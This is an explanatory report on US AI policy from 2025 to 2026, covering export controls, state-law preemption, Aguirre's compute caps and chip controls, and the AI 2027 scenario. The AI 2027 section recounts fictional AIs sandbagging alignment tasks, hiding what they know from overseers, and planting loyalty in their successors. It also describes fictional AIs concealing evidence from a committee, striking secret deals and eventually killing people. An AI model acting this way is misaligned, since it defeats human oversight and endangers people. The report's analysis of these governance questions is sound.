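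The administration preferred individual deals with other countries to a general system. In his last week in office, Biden had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have extended chip export controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2025 that it planned to rescind parts of the framework and write something more streamlined. It submitted a final rule for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

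A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security. Commerce had called Biden's framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with a draft of the new rule told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too.

The Department of Commerce authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It said the sales would promote "American AI dominance". The Wilson Center reported that, as of August 2026, the administration had not made major revisions to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

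### Licensing and state laws

Federal licensing of frontier developers had never advanced beyond Senate hearings and an outline, so in 2025 the dispute was mostly about whether states could regulate AI. The administration supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its allies attached to that summer's budget bill. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* explains that the proposal tied states' broadband funding to compliance. Opponents included defenders of states' rights and campaigners for children's online safety, who argued that the moratorium would harm consumers.

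Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, failed to negotiate a compromise, Construction Dive reported. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted with the majority only after the compromise had collapsed. Still, a Republican Senate had refused the president something he wanted on AI. The senators were protecting the states' power to regulate, but they did not create any federal power.

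The Action Plan came out later that month with a milder version. The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" so early on, whether state or federal. The plan said federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, and limit it if those rules might make the funding less effective. But it also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that were not too restrictive. Axios' *White House releases AI Action Plan* (2025) called the funding passage a nod to what Cruz had attempted.

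In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". According to the Wilson Center, the new order set up a process to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and linked that review to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge such laws.

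A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force had to persuade judges, and states could keep enforcing their laws unless it succeeded. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant might still discourage states from passing new laws.

The administration needed Congress to preempt state laws as broadly as it wanted, so in March 2026 the White House sent lawmakers its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Wilson Center, the White House asked them to protect children, prevent censorship, deal with the local effects of data centers and train workers. It also asked for a national AI standard that would override some state laws but leave states specified powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and their own purchasing. The administration did not ask Congress to license frontier developers, and when Trump signed an order on access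 to new models that June, he expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note.

Some members of Congress wanted more than the framework offered. On March 26, 2026, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Mike Lawler unveiled the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set rules on what developers of the largest models must publish about how they train them.

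The industry group TechNet supported federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, said companies might be wary of the FTC writing them, and Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the bill conflicted with the White House's goals. The bill was also a much smaller step than the plans required. Public disclosures would recover some of the information lost with Biden's order, but they would not give any federal agency the power to stop a training run.

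## Keep the Future Human, March 2025: compute caps and liability

Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* on March 5, 2025, six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, though he wrote the essay in his own name. Like ControlAI, he thinks nobody could control superintelligence, but his plan relies less on banning particular behaviors and more on hard limits on computing power, backed by the threat of lawsuits. He endorses *A Narrow Path* in a footnote but warns that it would take "even more political will" than his own plan.

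### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out long or complex tasks with little human oversight. A general system handles many kinds of task, including some it never trained for. An intelligent system, in his sense, matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous.

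When Aguirre wrote, he thought only humans combined all three at a high level. An AI that did so could replace people outright and do the research needed to improve itself. He expects that no one could control the result, and said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a person controlling superintelligence would be like "a fern controlling General Motors".

Keep the Future Human proposes that developers build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of the properties or have them only to a limited degree. Developers could combine several limited components into a more capable system, provided people could follow how the parts worked together. Any autonomous part would need a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers might eventually prove such guarantees mathematically, for example that a human can always shut a program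 down.

Aguirre admits that his plan would delay cures for some diseases. He answers that people can still build AGI later, but may not be able to recover from building it too soon. He also thinks the loss would be smaller than it sounds, since AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. A rule based only on the definition of AGI would therefore be hard to enforce, so he also proposes limiting compute.

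### Compute oversight and caps

The first of his four measures is compute oversight, which starts with a rule for counting compute. A standards body such as NIST would write the rule, and international bodies would follow. Under the definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's training compute includes fine-tuning, the preparation of its data and the training of any other model that produced that data. A small model trained on a large model's answers therefore has the large model's compute added to its total. Otherwise a company could train one huge model and use it to produce a series of strong small models that appeared to have required little compute.

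Developers would report every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They could begin with good-faith quarterly estimates, but would later have to include cryptographic proof of the compute used with each model output.

The second measure is a pair of caps:

- 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output of an AI model;
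- 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs.

A system running at the speed cap would take 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform as many operations as the training cap allows. The reporting thresholds have the same ratio. The speed cap applies to running a model, not to training it, so the 116 days are not a guaranteed warning period. A developer with a training cluster ten times faster than the speed cap could reach 10^27 FLOP in under 12 days.

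The cap on total computation includes what a model uses while working out an answer, so it partly constrains reasoning models like o1. But running at the speed cap for a full day uses only 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the total cap, so the speed cap is the more important limit on a finished model. Aguirre imagines superintelligence as, at a minimum, a large number of expert AIs running at 100 times human speed, which takes a lot of hardware.

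No model that existed in March 2025 had reached the training cap, but the margin may have been small. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported, a developer training at 10^26 FLOP that month would have reached the cap around November 2026.

The compute caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre doesn't expect them to prevent AGI, and he thinks dangerous AGI could appear below them unless they were set quite low, so he adds liability and safety standards.

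### Controls built into chips

In the *Keep the Future Human* chapter "How to not build AGI", Aguirre proposes backing the legal caps with hardware controls. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, much as modern phones do. A "governor" could then check the chip and restrict it remotely. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chip, but several parties could share the role so that none could act alone.

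Location checks rely on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a station sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away. Several stations can locate it more precisely, and the chip could shut down if it were in the wrong place.

A chip with allow-listed connections can communicate only with chips on an approved list. Training a large model requires very fast links between many chips, so the list limits the size of a training cluster.

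Metered permission lets a chip perform a set amount of computation, after which it stops until the governor renews its license. If each allowance is small, the governor can turn a model off by not renewing the license.

Apple can already disable stolen phones remotely, and Intel sells features it can switch on later in data center processors. Aguirre thinks the relevant AI chips could support a first version of his controls, partly through software updates, but that robust controls would require new generations of chips. Until the new chips replaced the old ones, an owner who avoided the updates could keep using unrestricted hardware. The White House included location checks in its July 2025 Action Plan, but as a way to enforce export controls.

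### Who acts first

Appendix B of the essay gives an example of how the caps could come into force:

1. The US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips. Washington also starts talks with other countries, and warns that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps.
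2. Within about a year, the president, by executive order, or an existing agency requires developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers have to build in controls, and clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission from a governor.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members impose the chip requirements at home and restrict exports to countries that stay out.
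4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. It agrees on compute limits with the member countries, which give them legal force. The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if safety guarantees become good enough.

In this example, the cap begins as a request and becomes law only in the fourth stage. The chip permissions in the second stage could enforce it sooner, but they also depend on the federal government. LawAI thinks a comprehensive licensing regime would need an act of Congress, which suggests that an executive order could not do all of this. The reference to American-made chips covers fewer chips than it seems to, because TSMC makes most AI chips, largely in Taiwan. The condition about doing business in the United States would apply to many more companies.

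Aguirre knew that his plan needed the US government to act first and that it was unwilling. He refers to Biden's order as "now rescinded" and asks for a stronger replacement, with a register whose training threshold is ten times lower than the one Trump had just abolished. He asks readers to suppose that the desire to stop AGI had become "widespread and powerful", rather than predicting that Trump would agree. He identifies political will as missing, and expects it to come from either a major public education campaign or a serious disaster caused by AI. On the essay's home page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, he more optimistically describes all four measures as politically feasible.

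Aguirre's main reason for hope is that stopping would be in governments' own interest. Countries race toward AGI because they assume it would give them power. Aguirre thinks it would take power from whoever built it, so a race between the United States and China only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first". If both governments believed this, neither would give up anything by stopping, and they would need a treaty only to make sure that the other side wasn't taking the risk of building it anyway. As a precedent, he notes that armies have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could.

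This argument depends on governments accepting that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that trusted its engineers to control AGI would still have a reason to race, and so would one that wanted the military benefits of systems just short of AGI. Aguirre admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing technologies they strongly want have a poor record. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

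### Objections to compute caps

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for the caps. *Keep the Future Human* cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at that rate, a developer could match a 10^27 FLOP model five years later with roughly 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre replies that the international agency could lower the cap, but concedes that at this rate a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Governments would then have to regulate by capability or risk. The caps would therefore only buy time, which is mostly how Aguirre presents them.

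The cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year, so the same speed threshold will apply to ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. If regulators also had to lower the cap, they would have to monitor far more people.

Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Aguirre had already answered this kind of objection. His rules would apply only to a handful of large companies and to fairly large clusters, and the governor would measure how much computing a chip did without reading the data or the model. Anyone could inspect the monitoring software to confirm this.

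This is a good answer as long as frontier training requires large clusters of specialized chips, but it gets weaker as algorithms and hardware improve. Aguirre also accepts that, at the national level, his plan looks a lot like nationalizing computation, though he prefers that to governments merging with the AI companies and controlling the most powerful models.

### Liability

Aguirre expects governments to be slow to write regulations, and his third measure is meant to work in the meantime. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, so lawmakers could raise the liability standard for the most dangerous systems without first writing detailed technical rules.

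An injured person in the United States usually has to show that a company was at fault. Aguirre thinks this is too difficult with AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and several companies may have contributed to one. He proposes that the law treat creating and operating a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Developers and hosts would then face strict liability, as owners of wild animals do, and would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could sue any of the responsible companies and leave the companies to divide the damages among themselves. Ordinary users would not face this liability.

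Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre wants this because lawsuits take years and may end in fines too small to matter to a large AI company.

A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through any of several safe harbors, for a system that is:

- small, with training compute and running speed at least ten times below the caps;
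- weak, meaning roughly below human experts at its intended tasks;
- narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks;
- passive, with very little ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification;
- demonstrably safe, secure and controllable.

Credible compute figures would be enough for the first of these. For the others, the developer would prepare a safety case for approval by an agency or an agency-credentialed auditor. Aguirre also wants legislation to say when a judge may order a company to halt dangerous work.

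The safe harbor for small models could become a large gap. A system trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would qualify even if it had all three dangerous properties, and better algorithms make such a system more likely every year. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose, so damages of ten times its assets deter it no more than damages of twice its assets. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks, and he uses it as a temporary substitute for licensing.

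Courts could put part of the plan in place without Congress, since most American injury law is state law, much of it made by judges. Aguirre points out that regulation and case law established strict liability for transporting explosives, gasoline and other hazardous materials. A state court could extend strict liability to advanced AI, but only after someone had been harmed and sued, and courts in other states could decide differently. Judges also can't set up an agency to approve safety cases, and they generally can't create new crimes for executives.

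A state legislature could declare some AI systems abnormally dangerous, define the safe harbors, and let residents sue over harm they suffered in the state, wherever the developer trained the model. A large state would have influence because few developers would want to give up its customers. Unless Congress preempted it, such a law could provide nearly everything Aguirre wants from liability. The main exception is an order to halt training, which a company could avoid by moving its work to another state.

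### Tiered standards

The fourth measure would base a system's requirements on how many of the three properties it has in strong form, with a final tier for systems above the compute caps.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
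| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus controllability, a permanent kill switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

RT-3 allows AGI in principle, although Aguirre thinks nobody should build it. He also thinks there is no known way to make an AI system reliably value what people care about, so a developer could hardly give the guarantees the tier requires. In practice, the tier bans AGI unless researchers find a way to provide those guarantees. It is also a licensing system, so like ControlAI's, it needs a competent regulator.

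Before training, regulators would have had to assign a model's tier using forecasts or, as a rough guide, compute. The rules would also have affected existing models. Aguirre lists OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence and the older GPT-4 as strong in generality. A model with both strengths would have needed an approved safety case and independent audits.

### The four measures without a federal regulator

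Compute oversight can partly work without US federal regulation. NIST or an international body could write the standard for counting compute without having power over developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already published guidelines, though Aguirre considers them less precise and says they leave out some of the compute he would count. The EU already requires notification at 10^25 FLOP under its AI Act. But none of these bodies can make developers report every large American training run or open their figures to inspectors.

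The compute caps in "Keep the Future Human" fail without US federal regulation. Nvidia could technically enforce them on its own chips, but it would have to turn away business from its biggest customers with no law requiring it to. Another country could cap the data centers in its territory, but developers would probably train elsewhere.

Liability partly works through the courts, and it could work almost fully if large states adopted it.

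The tiered standards would also partly work without US federal regulation, because Aguirre splits approval between governments. The country with jurisdiction over the developer, usually the United States, would approve training, and every country where people can use the model would approve deployment. European regulators could therefore require a safety case for an American model even if the United States didn't, but they would have no authority over a model that its developer used only within the United States.

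### Aguirre's later proposals

Aguirre expanded on his argument about self-interest in a second essay, *Control Inversion*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, quotes his complaint that a few corporations are "rolling the dice with all our future". In March 2026 Aguirre's institute backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They call for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. They also want legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. An accompanying poll of 1,004 likely voters provides some evidence of the public will Aguirre was looking for. In it, 72% said AI companies should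 be legally responsible for harms and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

Neither the declaration nor Aguirre's next list of demands includes compute caps. In a *Statement* released on September 24, during the UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026) called on "every country" to act immediately. He asked for licensing before development and before release, liability for companies and criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Earlier that week, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's last demand was that countries bar from their markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements, which a government can do without American help.

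## AI 2027, April 2025: the Oversight Committee and a deal with China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the arrival of superintelligence through a story with two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, a committee slows the leading developer down and people stay in charge, though perhaps only a few of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the second ending as their best guess at how the world might "muddle through" from the same starting point, not as a recommendation.

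The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His team published the scenario on April 3, 2025, four weeks after *Keep the Future Human*. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since moved their dates both earlier and later. They are much less confident in the scenario after 2026, when AI starts to speed up AI research, and think progress could then be about five times faster or slower than they describe.

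Congress passes no licensing law in either ending of *AI 2027*. The White House gets its influence from a contract and, in the slower ending, from the Defense Production Act (DPA). This federal role is quite different from the one in ControlAI's or Aguirre's plan. The scenario also has no compute cap. Before the story reaches 2026, the fictional company OpenBrain trains its model Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, four times Aguirre's limit.

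### From a contract to a committee

OpenBrain is the leading American developer, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In late 2026 the Defense Department steps up its contracts with OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research. In February 2027 the company shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute (which the real Commerce Department renamed two months after the scenario came out). OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because it thinks nobody else could stop it, since Congress and the courts are too slow.

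The president considers options up to nationalization but only adds security requirements to the contract. China then steals Agent-2's weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

Closer cooperation with the government makes OpenBrain more secretive. In May its contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and some employees who sympathize with AI safety lose their jobs because they might leak. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British AI institute before deployment, but it interprets deployment as public release, so Britain sees none of OpenBrain's internal models until August, when the White House gives close allies limited access to Agent-3. In July rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, and the president refuses. By August officials have drafted plans to take rivals' data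 centers under the Defense Production Act, and to bomb Chinese ones as a last resort. They also agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Chinese diplomats raise the idea of arms control, without success.

Agent-4 arrives in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and each week 300,000 copies make algorithmic progress that would ordinarily take a year. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a few areas the developers couldn't tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest.

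The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. The safety team describes this evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower gives to *The New York Times* in October.

Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which manages the project jointly for the company and the government. At this stage *AI 2027* describes the members only as company leaders and "several government employees". The White House considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

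The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. At a year of progress per week, even a short pause looks like a major setback.

### The slower ending

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It leaves Agent-4 running for now but locks the memory that the copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise.

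The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its past work. The copies contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand a model's internals and was hiding this because it planned to use the knowledge to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. This evidence is enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

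Next, the company retreats to a more transparent design, called Safer-1. The model has to reason in English, and its developers avoid training that reasoning to look good, since this could teach the model to hide its real thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can spot any plot by reading its reasoning. The developers can also try different training methods and check which goals each one produces. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2.

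OpenBrain loses its lead because of the retreat, so in November 2027 the president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, and these 10 to 20 people control the most powerful AI in the United States.

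Talks with China fail that December because neither government wants to look weak and neither trusts the other to comply. In February the president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". OpenBrain has superintelligence by April 2028, before any agreement exists.

The two countries' AIs negotiate the deal in July. The Chinese model, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray China in return for some of the resources in space. OpenBrain's model accepts and tells the White House everything. The public treaty promises peace, and both countries start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. This AI enforces both the treaty and the secret bargain. Two years later, the Chinese government falls to protests and a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that the United States controls.

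The slower ending includes a verified agreement, though one of the two governments doesn't know what it has signed. The agreement also doesn't prevent superintelligence, which was the purpose of the treaties that ControlAI and Aguirre wanted.

### The race ending

In the other ending, the committee hears the same evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result.

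OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop the project and ensures that none appears. In November China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president turns them down because the United States is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027, two months after the vote, was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

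In this ending, the two countries also agree by treaty in 2029 to end their arms buildup and install Consensus-1 under international monitoring. But here the AIs on both sides are misaligned, and so is Consensus-1, which they design together. Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

The inspections are of little use in this case because they can show that each country has installed the agreed AI, but not that the AI is safe. The treaty hardware is much the same in both endings, and the outcome depends on what the committee did about Agent-4 two years earlier.

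### What has to go right

Officials have to learn of the danger in time, and in the story they learn of it from a leak. About 50 federal officials know what Agent-2 can do, but only five of them work for the AI Safety Institute, and OpenBrain assures the president that its systems are obedient. Outside evaluators test a smaller public model in July and find it extremely dangerous. Nobody outside the company tests Agent-4, because OpenBrain hasn't released it. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that a model like Agent-4 would never be caught, though it says the story would be more optimistic if the AIs that automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English.

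The reporting duty in Biden's executive order might have given officials an earlier warning, because it covered the results of red-team tests, but that warning would not have been reliable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the order never required companies to run particular tests or to report particular abilities when they appeared.

The government also needs legal authority. It creates the committee by amending a contract, which requires OpenBrain's consent. This is easier than passing a law, but a company with less to gain from the White House could refuse. The DPA step also depends on consent. The rivals don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute. AI 2027 says that if their chief executives resisted, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Lawyers dispute whether the DPA authorizes this step.

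Then a small group has to make good decisions. In the slower ending it makes one, under heavy public pressure, and its later record is mixed. It backs the race with China, and it goes ahead with superintelligence while some of its alignment researchers beg for more time. Most of the safety case for that system comes from the AIs themselves. The members also have obvious conflicts of interest, since they could lose power by slowing down.

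Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a different sort of board for a government-run AGI project, made up of technical experts qualified to assess AI risk. Congress would give the board binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Developers would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage, and technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. This seems clearly better than a committee of executives and officials who vote once after a scandal, but it would need an act of Congress, which *AI 2027* didn't forecast.

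JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo about his later work. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In the slower ending, the losing side of the committee makes roughly the same argument. *AI 2027* answers it with the DPA. China never pauses in either ending, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, so it can lose a few months without falling behind.

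Finally, each country has to be able to check that the other is keeping the deal. *AI 2027* considers four methods:

- Intelligence agencies could look for large training runs with spies, hackers and satellites. This is the weakest method, because a country might hide a run on a well-protected server.
- Both countries could turn off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. This is the most reliable method and extremely costly. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research at about 5% of the former speed, which might not matter for a while but would eventually favor whichever side hid more.
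- Each chip could sit in a sealed box with a device that reports whether it is following the rules. Each country would help design the other's devices, supervise their installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. Some secret data centers would remain, but they would be too small to compete with the monitored ones.
- AI might make lie detectors good enough to question officials about cheating. Today's don't work very well, and politicians would have reasons to oppose better ones.

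In the story, superhuman AIs help to develop the sealed devices, so the authors' confidence in them isn't evidence of what a government could verify now. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends that CAISI and industry prototype verification technology, set up hardware for testing it and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. These are early steps, and a government that waited for a crisis before taking them would probably be too late.

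### Criticisms and replies

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls the race its only realistic path and says the slower ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". *AI 2027* concedes much of this, saying that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and relies on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles".

The committee's first move against Agent-4 is one of the less likely events in the scenario. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and is superhuman at research, so it might well see the decision coming. One AI 2027 author called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, or that the committee might meet out of its sight and lock the memory before it could react. If Agent-4 did get its way through persuasion, the result would be the race ending, so the objection is mostly an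 argument that the slowdown ending is improbable. AI 2027 doesn't claim that it is probable.

Other criticism concerns the scenario's single leading company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors when the story begins. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the real laboratories are much closer together, and that staff who move between them take ideas with them. The AI Futures Project expected the gaps to widen once the best models were speeding up their developers' research. It later explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two strong American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

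A committee that supervises one company can slow frontier development only if that company is well ahead or the government can also restrain the others. If three companies were a month apart, a 6–4 vote to slow down at one of them would mostly let the next one take the lead. The president would need to use the Defense Production Act, or something like it, much sooner and against companies with more to lose.

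*AI 2027 Response* argues that the American and Chinese AIs would struggle to agree on a treaty because their power is so unequal. In *AI 2027*, the AIs don't need to trust each other because they build the enforcement into Consensus-1 and the new chips. But the stronger AI would still need a reason to offer terms instead of waiting until it could dictate them.

The most serious objection to the slower ending is that it leaves a few people with nearly unlimited power, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as an irreversible concentration of power. In the story, some committee members fantasize about taking over the world, for example by giving the AIs secret loyalties that each generation of AIs passes to the next. A presidential candidate demands that Congress control the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

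As safeguards, the committee requires all its members to approve any change to the rules that the AIs follow, and lets each member read the others' conversations with the models. These measures do more to protect the members from each other than to protect the public from the committee. AI 2027 also suggests training AIs to obey the law and stay out of constitutional crises, and giving many people access to the same strategic advice.

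*AI 2027* doesn't claim that this would be enough, and it treats two outcomes as plausible. If the committee is divided, members who favor democracy could alert Congress, and control could spread from there to the public. Or ambitious members could purge their colleagues and keep power indefinitely, perhaps because they fear what an honest investigation would find about them. In another podcast interview, with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called the slower ending a "terrifying path" and said it was not one to aim for. In 2026 his team instead proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

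His team does think that voting to slow down is better than voting to race. They also write that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slower ending, and ask the companies to publish their own scenarios. The request is fair, because a company that expects to solve alignment late, with help from its own models and under competitive pressure, should be able to say who would decide whether to stop.

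### The forecast and the events of 2026

Federal officials became closely involved with frontier developers in 2026, but nobody created a committee with power over training. Trump's June order on access to new models ruled out mandatory licensing, and the AI task force he announced in October has worked through voluntary commitments. In early December 2026, no federal body could stop a developer from using its best model inside its own offices, as OpenBrain's committee could.

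The absence of an Oversight Committee doesn't refute the forecast yet, because the committee doesn't appear until October 2027, after a leak about a model frightens the public. The federal retreat from regulation in 2025 is also consistent with the scenario, in which the White House refuses to slow the leading company and talks mainly about beating China until the leak makes that position too hard to maintain. AI 2027 was right to expect government involvement without a licensing law. It was less accurate about the industry, since it described one leading company and the AI Futures Project itself saw several competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

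### Which steps need the White House

The Defense Department and AI companies can cooperate on security without a regulator. The department can sign contracts under existing law, and a company that fears Chinese spies has reasons to want its help. In the story, though, this cooperation does little to make the models safer, and it gets some of the people who worry about the models fired.

The warning partly works. An employee can go to a newspaper whatever the administration thinks, but outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

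A developer could also recreate part of the Oversight Committee on its own, by giving an outside board the power to halt internal use of a model and filling it with technical experts instead of executives. The board couldn't bind any other company, and the developer might be able to dissolve it after an unwelcome vote.

Bringing in outside researchers and keeping a model's reasoning readable both work without federal regulation, since a developer can do them on its own. In AI 2027, they uncover Agent-4's deception and make an aligned successor possible. But they also make OpenBrain lose its lead, which it regains only because the president takes its rivals' compute.

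That step fails without the president, because no private company can compel its competitors to shut down. The agreement with China also fails. Universities, companies and philanthropists could still build and test the verification devices in advance, which would shorten the negotiations if an American government ever wanted to negotiate.

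## State and European laws as substitutes, 2025 and 2026

Congress has never passed a law for frontier developers, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. These laws make companies assess the risks of their models and report serious incidents, and Illinois will add yearly audits. None of them requires a developer to get permission before training a model. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

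### The four laws

California's law grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of S.B. 1047. Newsom then commissioned a report on what the state should do instead, and the report proposed an approach known as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may turn out to be bad, but waiting leaves people unprotected, so a first law should mainly generate evidence for later ones.

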